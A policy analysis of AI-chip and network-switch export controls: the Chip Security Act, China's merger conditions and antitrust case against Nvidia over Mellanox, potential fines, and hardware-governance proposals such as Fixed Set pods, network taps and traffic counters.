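The Chip Security Act, a bill to stop the smuggling of AI chips, had not passed Congress by mid-November 2026. At that time, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it as one of three chip-security bills that might be added to the Senate's annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, expected the final text of the defence bill in December.

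The bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to show whether someone has diverted them. Commerce could choose inspections, statements from the company or signals from the chip. With signals, a trusted server contacts the chip and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 200 kilometres through fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Commerce would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement.

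The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said that Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could meet them.

The bill as introduced in May 2025 applied to products in the AI chip entries, such as 3A090 and 4A090, so it would not cover a switch without an AI processor. To extend the bill to AI switches, Congress would first have to define them. Naming their entry, 5A991, would not be enough because it also covers ordinary telecommunications equipment.

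### Should the United States license switches?

The best argument for licensing is that it would involve only four chip designers and, even for a very large cluster, a few thousand devices. Licence applications could also help the government find processors it had missed. Someone who had smuggled in 20,000 AI chips would still need switches to connect them, and would have to explain to BIS why an apparently small data centre needed hundreds of the fastest ones.

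Ordinary data centres buy the same switches, which is the usual objection to controlling them. That objection is weaker than it was, because spending on networks for AI servers overtook spending on networks for the rest of the data centre in 2026, and AI buyers have the most use for 1.6 Tbps ports. If BIS required export licences only for the fastest switches, the rule would probably affect relatively few unrelated sales at first. The share of unrelated sales would grow within a few years as ordinary data centres moved to the same speeds, and BIS would have to keep raising the threshold.

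Makers could also work around a threshold, as Nvidia did with chips in 2022, by selling switches just below it, and buyers could use more of them. BIS tried to close this gap for AI chips with the density test. That test has no good equivalent for networks, because engineers build any large network by joining many smaller switches. A threshold low enough to stop a buyer from using 25.6 Tbps chips would cover equipment that ordinary data centres have been installing since about 2020.

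Chinese substitutes are a bigger problem. BIS said in its 2023 rule that it had aimed its controls at "key gateway items" that China needs and does not make itself. Advanced switches fit that description better in 2022 than they do now, because Huawei and Centec have since partly caught up. Nvidia would also face a conflict of laws, because it promised China's competition authority to keep supplying Mellanox products there.

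Stockpiling before controls began would also limit their effect. BIS declined to give companies six months' notice of the 2022 controls, partly because Chinese buyers would have stockpiled equipment. Switches are easier to stockpile than processors because a cluster needs far fewer of them.

These objections apply mainly to refusing licences. If the aim is to gather information, BIS could use something like the exception it created for gaming chips. The maker would notify BIS of a large order before shipping it, and could go ahead unless BIS objected within 25 days. One notice under that exception covers all the shipments in a purchase order, so the paperwork for a few hundred large switch orders a year would be modest. Most buyers would have little reason to change supplier over a 25-day wait, although a buyer with smuggled processors would have a reason to.

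BIS could also publish guidance on how the supercomputer rule applies to switches, without creating a new entry or setting a speed threshold. Makers would then know when they needed to apply for a license to supply a large Chinese cluster, and ordinary sales would be unaffected. The rule would still depend on what the maker knew about the buyer, so BIS would need to require distributors to give makers the final customer's name and the switches' destination site.

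## China's merger conditions on Mellanox and its antitrust case against Nvidia

In April 2020, China's competition authority, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), let Nvidia buy Mellanox, the Israeli company behind Nvidia's InfiniBand and Ethernet products, but required Nvidia to keep supplying AI processors and network equipment to Chinese customers. American export rules, however, require Nvidia to get a licence to sell its most powerful AI processors in China. SAMR found in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the merger conditions, but it had not published a final decision by December 2026.

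### Why China could hold up the deal

China's Anti-Monopoly Law applies to mergers anywhere in the world if the companies sell enough in China. In 2019, two merging companies had to notify the Chinese regulator SAMR if their combined worldwide sales exceeded 10 billion yuan and each had sales in China of more than 400 million yuan (about $60 million), which was roughly a twentieth of Mellanox's annual revenue. Mellanox's customers included the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent, according to Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020). Nvidia's Chinese sales ran to billions of dollars.

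SAMR could order Nvidia and Mellanox to undo a merger it hadn't approved, and both had a large Chinese business to lose, though it had no power over shareholders in Israel or the United States who wanted to sell their shares. The deal's closing also depended on regulators' approval. China approved it last, after the European Commission and Mexico had done so and the American waiting period had ended (AIwire, 2020).

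SAMR could also have ended the deal by taking too long to review it. A review had three phases of up to 30, 90 and 60 days. The law firm Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020) gives the dates. The companies filed in April 2019, but SAMR did not formally accept the filing until 15 August. They withdrew it on 9 February 2020, two days before the 180 days ran out, and SAMR accepted a new filing on 12 February, which started a new 180-day review. The companies' own deadline for completing the deal was 10 June. In 2018, the American chip designer Qualcomm had abandoned its purchase of the Dutch chipmaker NXP after waiting about 18 months for China's approval.

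Nvidia therefore had good reason to offer generous terms. It submitted its final version of the conditions on 10 April 2020, and SAMR approved the deal six days later. The European Commission had cleared the merger without conditions the previous December, in *Case M.9424* (2019).

### The harm SAMR feared

SAMR examined three markets, both worldwide and in China. Akin Gump gives the market shares from the decision.

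| Market | Leading company | Worldwide share | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators (Nvidia's AI processors) | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated network interconnect equipment | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet adapters (network cards) | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

Nvidia and Mellanox sold different products, so the merger didn't remove a competitor from any of these markets. SAMR worried that the merged company would use its strength in one market to win another. If a Chinese cloud company wanted Nvidia processors and a rival's network cards, Nvidia could refuse to sell the processors separately, delay the order, or make its processors work badly with the rival's cards. The customer would have almost no other supplier, because Nvidia held at least 95% of the Chinese market for processors.

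SAMR also feared that Nvidia would misuse rivals' secrets. A company developing an AI processor has to share technical details with its network supplier before launch so that their products work together. Once Nvidia owned Mellanox, those details would go to the processor maker's biggest competitor.

Caixin reported that some Chinese buyers also feared American ownership would eventually put Mellanox's equipment on US lists of restricted products. A semiconductor expert told Caixin that the risk was small because Mellanox did its research and development in Israel.

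### The five public conditions

SAMR published five of the seven conditions and withheld two. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* summarises the public ones:

1. Nvidia may not force customers to buy products together or impose other unreasonable terms.
2. It must keep supplying the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
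3. Nvidia's processors must keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's equipment with other companies' processors.
4. Nvidia must keep Mellanox's open-source commitments for the software that sends data between two machines or combines data from many.
5. It must protect the confidential information of other manufacturers.

The second condition has caused the most trouble. According to *An Overview of Recent FRAND Remedies in China* (Bai, Man and Yan, 2022), it requires Nvidia to honour existing contracts, treat customers alike on price, delivery and after-sales service, and keep its service at least as good as before the merger. It also bars Nvidia from refusing, restricting or delaying supply. The condition covers Nvidia's own AI processors as well as Mellanox's network equipment, so SAMR used the purchase of a network company to secure China's supply of processors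 too.

Nvidia must also let customers, distributors and equipment makers buy and store enough of both products for a year's use. Akin Gump had never seen SAMR impose such a duty, and thought SAMR wanted to protect buyers against tighter American export controls. A year's stock would help a buyer that bought it before a new rule took effect.

SAMR judges whether a customer's terms are fair by comparing them with what the customer got before the merger and with what other customers get. Bai and colleagues note that in some European cases, the merged company also has to treat outsiders as well as it treats its own businesses. SAMR doesn't require this, so Nvidia could perhaps keep scarce switches for its own racks and still pass SAMR's test, as long as it kept all outside customers waiting equally.

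Accounts of the open-source condition differ. Yicai Global's *China Signs Off on Nvidia’s USD6.9 Billion Mellanox Deal* reported that Nvidia had to make the software in Mellanox's devices open source. Akin Gump and EconoTimes describe a narrower duty to keep Mellanox's existing open-source commitments, and their account is probably right. Even this narrower duty gives Chinese users some protection, because American export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, and users can keep running and modifying their copies if Nvidia stops supplying the hardware.

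To protect rivals' information, Nvidia must sign confidentiality agreements, store the information separately and train its staff. According to Akin Gump, it must also keep its processor and network teams completely separate and stop them from exchanging confidential information. Nvidia now designs processors, switches and racks together, which is hard to reconcile with that separation. SAMR could probably have found grounds for a complaint here even without US chip restrictions.

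The conditions do not expire automatically. Nvidia became eligible to ask SAMR to lift them in April 2026, after six years, and SAMR decides based on market competition. Stan (2026) notes in *US lawmaker says Nvidia kept tech abroad to win China's Mellanox approval* that they remain binding until SAMR agrees. Neither Akin Gump nor EconoTimes mentions an exception for sales that export law forbids.

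### The two withheld conditions

Akin Gump believed that the Mellanox decision was the first merger decision that SAMR or its predecessor had published with redactions. In 2020 it guessed that the redactions were made for national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections. It also mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that the negotiators had discussed keeping Nvidia's and Mellanox's research and development separate.

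Part of the answer came in December 2026. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, gave an interview under oath to the leaders of two committees of the US House of Representatives on 2 December. The committees published the transcript five days later. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes three points from it:

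- Nvidia agreed, to win China's approval, to keep Mellanox's engineering operations and staff in Israel.
- Teter believed that Chinese regulators feared a move to the United States could cut off Chinese customers.
- Nvidia had already planned to keep the operation in Israel.

The first and third points concern Nvidia's own conduct, which its top lawyer should know about. The second is his belief about SAMR's motives. SAMR has not confirmed it, but it fits the fears Caixin reported in 2020.

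Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a similar account to a Senate committee on 3 December. He called the agreement non-public rather than secret, and said that Nvidia had intended to keep its engineers in Israel and expand there (Kim, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang Acknowledges Nonpublic Agreement With China Over Mellanox Deal*). Nvidia's Israeli workforce has roughly doubled since the purchase. But Nvidia could have changed its own plan without asking anyone, which is not true of a promise to SAMR.

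Lawmakers described the agreement in stronger terms. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said after the interview that Nvidia had promised not to move "key technology back to the United States". He didn't say which technology he meant. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) calls it a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party". Teter, however, spoke of engineering operations and staff, and the agreement was with a government regulator. The word "back" is also misleading, because Mellanox began in Israel and did its research there, although it had a second headquarters in California.

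CBS News, citing Chinese corporate and government filings, reported that the agreement had helped state-controlled Chinese companies circumvent American export controls and buy thousands of Nvidia's chips. The Associated Press's account of Teter's testimony contains no such admission. A promise about engineers in Israel also wouldn't explain purchases of AI processors, which come from a different part of Nvidia. The public condition on stockpiling might explain some of them, but stocking up before a rule takes effect doesn't break the rule.

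CBS also reported that Nvidia took more than three years to tell investors about the agreement. However, SAMR had disclosed the existence of two confidential conditions in its published decision, and Caixin reported this two days later.

The exact contents of the two conditions are still uncertain. The Associated Press describes Nvidia's promise about Israel as redacted in documents, so that promise is probably one of the conditions, or part of one. No one has publicly identified the other.

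### What keeping engineers in Israel does for Chinese buyers

Where Mellanox's engineers work matters because US export rules cover foreign-made switches only in certain cases. If the engineers moved to California, their new designs would be American technology. They would need to consider US rules whenever they shared a design with anyone abroad, and BIS would find it easier to extend its rules to the finished switches.

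SAMR had the example of Huawei, which the United States had put on its Entity List in May 2019, shortly after the merger filing. American suppliers could still sell Huawei some products made outside the United States, potentially including Mellanox equipment from Israel.

By keeping the engineers in Israel, SAMR made an American cut-off slower and more complicated, but it could not prevent one. The United States could extend its export-control tests to cover foreign-made switches, as it already has for AI chips. Congress could also forbid American companies to sell certain switches through any subsidiary, wherever its engineers work. Israel might tighten its own export controls if Washington asked.

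### The antitrust case

On 9 December 2024, SAMR opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had kept its promises. Nvidia responded that it "competes on merit". A week before the investigation opened, the United States had tightened its export controls on chipmaking machines and on high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need. *Nvidia slapped with a Chinese antitrust probe as Beijing collects ‘bargaining chips’* (Lim, 2024) connected the investigation with Donald Trump's coming return to the presidency.

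On 15 September 2025 SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision, and said it would investigate further, according to *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. SAMR didn't say which conditions Nvidia had broken. JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025) reports that SAMR would decide on penalties only after the further investigation.

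Nvidia has said in its filings that the findings concern its compliance with American export controls, which limit it to selling less powerful chips in China. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, it had already described the question as whether obeying those controls discriminated unfairly against Chinese customers. SAMR has not published its own account, so Nvidia's is the only explanation available. It is plausible, but it also suits Nvidia, because breaking a promise under legal compulsion looks better than bundling products.

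The timing suggests that trade politics played a large part. American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in Madrid that week, and China had just opened an anti-dumping case over a different kind of American chip (Kahn 2025, *China says Nvidia violated antitrust laws as it ratchets up pressure*). The United States had been restricting Nvidia's sales since October 2022, yet SAMR waited more than two years to open its case. SAMR would have had reason to act sooner if it had mainly wanted to restore supply.

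China was also reducing demand for Nvidia's chips at the time. Kahn notes that it had told publicly owned data centres to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers. SAMR was thus accusing Nvidia of failing to supply a market that another part of the government was closing to it. The two policies are compatible because China can bargain with an open case even if it doesn't want more chips.

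China appears to have traded away its case against Nvidia a few weeks later. On 1 November 2025 the White House said that China would end its investigations of American companies in the semiconductor supply chain, including antitrust cases. In the same deal, the United States suspended its export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China's commerce ministry mentioned only a consensus on how to handle certain companies' cases.

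Thirteen months later, SAMR had neither published a final decision nor announced that it had closed the case. It may have shelved the investigation. But an unfinished case is useful to China, which can revive the threat at any time without justifying a new investigation.

### How large the fine could be

Press accounts differ on how large the fine could be. Kahn gives 1% to 5% of the previous year's sales in China. Caixin's *China Escalates Antitrust Scrutiny of Nvidia Over Mellanox Deal* (2025) gives up to 10%, or about $580 million, and up to $2.9 billion for a particularly serious violation.

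Caixin's percentages match the law. Article 58 of the Anti-Monopoly Law, as amended in 2022, sets three levels for a merger that breaks the rules:

- If the violation doesn't restrict competition, the maximum is 5 million yuan, or about $700,000.
- If it does or may restrict competition, the maximum is 10% of the previous year's sales.
- If it is particularly serious, Article 63 lets SAMR multiply the fine by two to five.

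The amendment took effect on 1 August 2022. Before then, the maximum fine was 500,000 yuan. The first American limits on Nvidia's AI processors came later that year, so the higher fines would apply to anything Nvidia withheld because of those limits.

The result depends heavily on which year SAMR uses. The law doesn't say to count only sales in China, but Chinese authorities did so when they fined Qualcomm in 2015 and Alibaba in 2021. The table applies the percentages to Nvidia's sales in China, including Hong Kong, from its annual reports.

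| Nvidia's financial year | Sales in China | 10% | Five times that |
|---|---|---|---|
| To January 2023 | $5.8 billion | $0.58 billion | $2.9 billion |
| To January 2024 | $10.3 billion | $1.03 billion | $5.2 billion |
| To January 2025 | $17.1 billion | $1.71 billion | $8.6 billion |

Caixin's estimate uses the first row. The second seems more likely, because SAMR based Alibaba's fine on the year before it opened its investigation. For Nvidia, that year would be 2023. A fine of $1.03 billion would equal less than six days of Nvidia's recent networking revenue, going by Sean's estimate.

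Nvidia could also argue for the lowest level. If it withheld chips because of American law, the main effect was to give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers more customers rather than drive them out of the market. SAMR might answer that Chinese cloud companies became less able to compete with foreign ones. But merger law deals with competition in the markets affected by the merger, and SAMR's 2020 decision concerned processors and network equipment, not cloud services.

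Article 58 also allows SAMR to order a company to sell shares or assets and restore the situation that existed before the merger. Nvidia has spent more than six years building Mellanox's technology into its products, and SAMR has no way to seize a business in Israel. SAMR could more realistically order changes to how Nvidia sells in China, or make it difficult for Nvidia to get its next acquisition approved.

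### One state orders supply and another forbids it

Suppose a Chinese cloud company had a contract for 1,000 of Nvidia's A100 processors when the United States began requiring an export licence for them in October 2022, and BIS refused the licence. SAMR's conditions would require Nvidia to honour the contract and not restrict supply, but American law would forbid it to ship the processors. Nvidia could not resolve this conflict by changing its contracts or redesigning its products.

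The conflict is much narrower for network equipment.

| Product and Chinese buyer | SAMR's condition | American rule | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor above the US limits | Supply it | Licence needed | Yes, if BIS refuses |
| Slower processor within the limits | Supply it | No licence needed | Only if SAMR counts the slower chip as discrimination |
| Ethernet switch for an unlisted company's ordinary data centre | Supply it | Normally no licence | No |
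| Any product shipped from the United States to a listed company | Supply it | Licence needed | Yes, if BIS refuses |

The second row may well be the crux of SAMR's case. Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, and later the H20, while customers elsewhere could buy faster chips. SAMR normally requires similar terms for customers in equivalent conditions. Nvidia can argue that a buyer who needs an American licence is in a different position from one who doesn't. SAMR can reply that the condition was meant to protect Chinese customers from exactly this difference.

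SAMR has a reasonable legal argument. Nvidia accepted the conditions to get a deal it badly wanted, when Huawei was already on the Entity List. The stockpiling clause suggests that everyone involved had considered the possibility of tighter controls. Nvidia could have asked for an exception for export law, and SAMR could have weighed that request when deciding whether to approve the merger.

Nvidia answers that nobody can reasonably promise to break another country's law. Fair and reasonable terms could mean supplying whatever the law allows, and Nvidia did design chips for China whenever American rules allowed them. If SAMR's aim is supply, fining Nvidia also doesn't help, because the company would still need an American export licence.

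In practice, Nvidia followed American law because the threatened penalties for breaking it were heavier. An employee who wilfully breaks American export law can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can ban a company from exporting. Nvidia has its headquarters and many of its senior staff in the United States. China can fine Nvidia and restrict its Chinese sales, which American controls had already reduced. Faced with those penalties, almost any American company would follow American law and try to negotiate with China.

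The export controls also weakened China's threat directly. As Nvidia sells less in China, it has less to lose there, and a fine based on a later year's Chinese sales would be smaller. Nvidia lobbied hard in Washington for licences for the sake of its Chinese revenue, and it might have lobbied harder if SAMR had threatened it when China was still a large and growing part of its business.

If the United States began licensing AI switches, the conflict would spread to the third row of the table. SAMR could then open a case over the Mellanox products, and its claim would be stronger than the one it has over processors, because the merger was about network equipment. That would probably not stop American officials, but they would have to expect China to respond against Nvidia in particular, even if the rule treated all switch makers alike.

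### Broadcom's purchase of Brocade

Conditions on a network merger don't have to put a company in this position. In August 2017 China's commerce ministry, which handled mergers before SAMR existed, approved Broadcom's purchase of Brocade. Brocade made switches for Fibre Channel, a type of network that connects servers to storage. Broadcom sold Fibre Channel chips to Brocade's main rival, Cisco, and also made the adapters that connect servers to these networks.

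China's fears resembled those in the Mellanox case. It worried that Broadcom might pass Cisco's plans to its new Brocade division, or make Brocade's switches work badly with other companies' adapters. China required Broadcom to protect rivals' information, keep the switches compatible and refrain from bundling. The conditions last ten years, until August 2027. Akin Gump links the long duration of the conditions in both cases to the time and money a new competitor would need.

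American and European authorities had much the same concerns about Broadcom as China did. The US Federal Trade Commission ordered it to protect Cisco's confidential information, and the European Commission required compatibility and similar safeguards. Broadcom could satisfy all three governments because no export law stops a company from protecting a competitor's confidential information.

Four of the five public conditions on Nvidia are of this kind. Only the duty to supply conflicts directly with American export law. It also does the most for China's access to AI hardware, so SAMR had little incentive to leave it out.

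### What a government can get from merger control

Supply duties have become common in China. Bai and colleagues found them in seven of SAMR's ten published conditional approvals between 2020 and early 2022, and six of those seven deals involved semiconductors. SAMR's conditions sometimes cover products that had raised no competition concern. When AMD bought Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, SAMR required it to maintain its level of research investment in China. Bai and colleagues suggest that SAMR also uses such conditions to protect China's economic development, and that Chinese companies treat its consultations as a chance to secure better terms.

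Three of the four leading designers of AI switch chips, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco, have accepted Chinese merger conditions. When Cisco bought the optical chip maker Acacia in 2021, it promised to keep supplying Chinese customers with certain Acacia chips. China got these promises without designing or making any of the companies' switch chips.

SAMR is less well equipped to check that companies keep its merger conditions. It relies on outside monitors, usually law or accounting firms. Bai and colleagues think such monitors are better at overseeing the sale of a business than at judging whether two chip buyers got equivalent terms. In several European cases, a customer with a complaint can use a fast-track procedure and then go to arbitration. A Chinese customer can report a problem to SAMR or the monitor but has no guaranteed procedure after that. This gives SAMR wide discretion over when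 to act, which helps it bargain but makes the conditions a less reliable way to secure supply.

A government interested in AI governance could also use merger review to require the company to keep a record of every large switch order, or to support a common way of measuring traffic. Neither condition would conflict with another country's export law, although privacy and trade-secret rules might limit what the company could hand over. The authority would need a legal basis, however. European and American authorities generally have to connect their conditions to a harm to competition, and it would be difficult to justify a record of who is building large AI clusters that way. SAMR has been much more willing to impose conditions that go beyond competition.

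The conditions would also bind only the merging company. If Marvell agreed to keep records, Broadcom would not have to, and buyers who disliked the record-keeping could buy from Broadcom instead. The authority could bind each of the other makers only when that maker attempted a large acquisition, which might take a decade or never happen.

Marvell's planned purchase of the laser maker Lumentum is China's next obvious opportunity to impose merger conditions. If the deal needs SAMR's approval, China could ask Marvell to guarantee supplies of both lasers and switch chips. Marvell would be wise to insist on an exception for export law, but SAMR could let the review continue as the deadline approached.

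## The Fixed Set proposal for limits built into network hardware

Export licences apply when a company sells a switch, and merger conditions apply when one company buys another. Neither stops a customer from buying processors in small, permitted batches and later joining them into one large cluster. The *Fixed Set* proposal would put a limit in the hardware, so that an AI processor could exchange data at full speed only with an approved group of other processors.

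### What Kulp and colleagues proposed

Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed the Fixed Set in a working paper in January 2024. According to the paper's subtitle, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the aim was to "exempt items" that would otherwise fall under the export-control entries for AI chips. Nvidia could then export processors without a licence if they had the limit built in.

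rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* offers a similar bargain. Buyers in less trusted countries could import more chips, up to 1,700, if the chips had a security certificate from BIS. Selling chips in fixed sets is one of the ways rebuilding.tech suggests of meeting the certificate's goals.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) credits the RAND paper with first stating the idea. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, BIS had already asked for comments on a closely related proposal to limit links outside an approved pod of chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second. The think tank CNAS (2024) discussed that version in a report published ten days before RAND's.

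O'Gara and colleagues, including Kulp, explain how a Fixed Set would work. The maker assembles chips into a *pod* and authorises each one to connect only with the others in it. Every chip has a *root of trust*, a protected circuit that lets the other chips confirm what they are connected to. The chips check their own firmware for changes and the pod for extra chips, and stop working if they find either. Links out of the pod still work, but slowly.

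Slow links hinder training far more than ordinary use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model must send and receive about 1.34 terabytes of gradients at every step, and a step might last 10 seconds. A pod of 72 processors that only answers users' questions needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. At that rate, one step's gradients would take 11 days to send. Researchers disagree about the right limit, and their suggestions range from about a megabyte to a gigabyte per second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the goal as making large training runs prohibitively slow, for example 100 times slower.

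The size of the pod matters as much as the speed of the network outside it. Xu and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 405B imply that 72 H100s would need about 42 years to train it. With 1,152 H100s, the largest group Nvidia plans to connect with NVLink, training would take 2.6 years. With 9,216, the number of chips in Google's Ironwood system, it would take about four months. Newer processors would be faster. A rule that accepted each maker's scale-up system as one pod would therefore hold back Nvidia's customers but barely affect Google. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests pods of roughly a hundred chips.

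O'Gara and colleagues also describe a more flexible version, the *adjustable cap*. Chips check one another's identity before exchanging data, and each may communicate with only a certain number of others. A regulator can raise or lower that number after the sale. This would be useful when a company's permission changes, but an attacker could raise the cap by forging an instruction.

### How close the technology is

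*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates networking limits inside AI chips as "speculative", its lowest category, which covers concepts with no clear way to build them. It rates limits on cluster size imposed by equipment outside the chips as near-term, meaning that they need engineering but no fundamental research. The near-term rating is encouraging for proposals to use switches, which are outside the chips.

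Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, note that most proposals for hardware enforcement are still policy ideas rather than designs an engineer could build. Their simulations suggest that slowing a chip down is relatively easy. They cut a simulated A100's performance by up to 80% by limiting access to the memory inside the chip, using fewer than about 10,000 extra one-bit storage circuits. One of their four methods is a rate limiter, which a slow network port also needs. But they didn't test network ports, and their circuits don't have to identify which other chips belong to an approved group.

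Amodo has built the closest thing to a working limit on network speed, a prototype that restricts bandwidth for individual server trays. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it uses programmable network cards. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes fixed sets in its plan for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, but acknowledges that some mechanisms requiring new hardware aren't ready.

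### What a switch maker would have to do

Suppose a government approves a group of 500 processors. The group could be connected with four switch chips, each with a capacity of 102.4 terabits per second split into 512 ports of 200 gigabits per second. Each processor would connect directly to one port on every chip, giving it 800 gigabits per second in total and leaving 12 ports per chip for links outside the group. Each chip could then check every processor itself. In a larger group with two tiers of switches, the upper switches would have to rely on the lower ones to identify the processors below them.

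The maker would first give each switch an identity that nobody can copy, by putting a secret key in the switch chip at the factory. An Ethernet address isn't enough, because an owner can change it in software. When someone connects a processor, the processor sends the switch a random number. The switch signs the number with its key, and the processor checks the signature against the maker's public record. The switch then checks the processor in the same way. Any network card between them would have to pass these messages on.

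Next, the switch looks for the processor on its approved list. A list of 500 fingerprints, at 32 bytes each, takes up only 16 kilobytes. Every port starts at the low rate and moves to full speed only for a processor on the list. One check at start-up wouldn't be enough, because the owner could later swap an approved processor for another. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all the high-speed traffic and giving the keys only to approved chips. Repeating the identity check at random times would be simpler but less secure.

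The list has to change sometimes, since processors in large clusters regularly fail. To replace one, the owner would ask the regulator for a signed message naming the old processor and the new one. The switch would check the signature against a public key wired into its circuits. The message would also have to contain a fresh random number from the switch, so the owner couldn't reuse an old approval.

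*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) presents a circuit of this kind for AI processors. It needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 copies would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Anyone who stole the signing key could approve anything, so Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. Petrie's circuit shuts a chip down if the chip's permission runs out. A Fixed Set needs permission only for changes, so losing contact with the regulator would delay repairs but leave the cluster running.

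Unless changes to the limit must be signed, the buyer can alter it like any other setting. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* finds this weakness in the 2022 export rule, which let makers sell chips with "configurable" link speeds that buyers could adjust later.

Finally, the maker would report each sale, giving the switch's identity, the group it belongs to and the buyer. An inspector who found a switch in a data centre that was missing from these reports would then have grounds to ask where it came from.

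Current products have parts of most of these functions, but the owner usually controls them.

| Duty | What current products offer | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | The H100 has factory keys and many switch boxes have a security chip, but Broadcom, Marvell and Cisco do not appear to advertise a key inside the switch chip | Designers of switch chips and AI processors |
| Store the approved list | Address filters and partitions, which the administrator can change | The chip designer to protect the memory, and the box maker to load the list |
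| Slow down other ports | Rate limiters in Ethernet switch chips, which the administrator sets | The chip designer |
| Accept only signed changes | Signed firmware on the H100 and many switches, but no list that only a regulator can change | The chip designer, and a regulator to hold the key |
| Report sales | Serial numbers and delivery addresses | Box makers, and chip sellers such as Broadcom through their contracts with them |

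Nvidia could implement the Fixed Set proposal most easily because it designs the processor, the network card and the switch, and its fabric-management software can already confine NVLink traffic to chosen groups. Broadcom would need box makers to cooperate on the list and the sales reports, and processor makers to cooperate on the identity check.

### Monitoring the network instead

A government could settle for measuring the traffic between processors. This wouldn't stop an owner from building a larger cluster than declared, but it could reveal one.

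Counters are the simplest tool. Sarbakysh and Moskvin installed a small program on two servers with four A100 processors in total, and recorded how many bytes passed from one server to the other. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Answering text questions averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, and image generation, the heaviest of the permitted uses they tried, reached about 700 kilobytes per second. An alarm set at 1 megabyte per second separated training from the permitted uses, except when a server was loading a model.

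Counters measure only volume, so they reveal little about users and still work on encrypted traffic, but they can't distinguish one model from another. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their own version "trivially spoofable" because it runs on the owner's machines, where the owner could change the numbers. A switch maker could make the counts more reliable by having the switch chip sign them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites software that used logs of power, network traffic and processor activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software against a hardware owner who disguises the training.

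A *tap* copies the traffic itself. On an optical cable, a passive splitter sends 5 to 10% of the light to a recorder, and the rest continues to its destination. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that tapping the links of individual chips would be very difficult, and that taps on servers or switches may reveal less. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the cost of taps as a share of the total cost of the data centre.

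| Position of the tap | What it could show | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the data centre | Requests going in and results coming out | Work whose results stay inside | Less than 0.01% |
| Links to storage | Which models and data the processors load | The calculations themselves | About 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Optical links between groups of processors | Samples of gradients and other shared calculations | Traffic that stays within a group | About 0.2% to 1.5% |
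| Copper links inside a rack | Calculations split across the rack | Work on a single processor | No estimate, but probably high |

Recording all the data sent between groups would take far too much storage, so Cankaya proposes recording random samples. In one example, every outgoing link from a group of 256 processors has a splitter, and an optical selector connects one link at a time to the recorder. The owner can't predict which link will be recorded. The equipment costs about $25,000 for a group worth $12 million. An inspector would then have someone rerun a small part of the declared training and check that it produces the gradients in the sample.

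An inspector can use taps without receiving the owner's data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a design in which the inspector receives only hashes of the traffic at the data centre's edge. The owner keeps the original data and, when challenged, sends it to a separate facility that checks it in confidence. The owner also taps the inspector's cable to confirm that only hashes are leaving. If an owner misreports one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

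Hashes work less well for gradients. Repeating a calculation on AI processors may not give exactly the same result, and a tiny difference changes the whole hash. The tap might therefore have to store the sampled gradients themselves, which owners would be more reluctant to allow.

Encryption can also make traffic harder to check. The owner can usually save the keys and give them to the checking facility later, but not if the keys stay inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of the processor that even the machine's owner can't read. Cankaya reports that Nvidia is extending this protection to NVLink, while Google's and Amazon's AI processors do not encrypt the links between chips. The Fixed Set and taps could conflict, because encryption that keeps unapproved chips off the network may also hide the traffic from inspectors. Before the maker finished the chip, a government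 that wanted both would have to settle who holds the keys.

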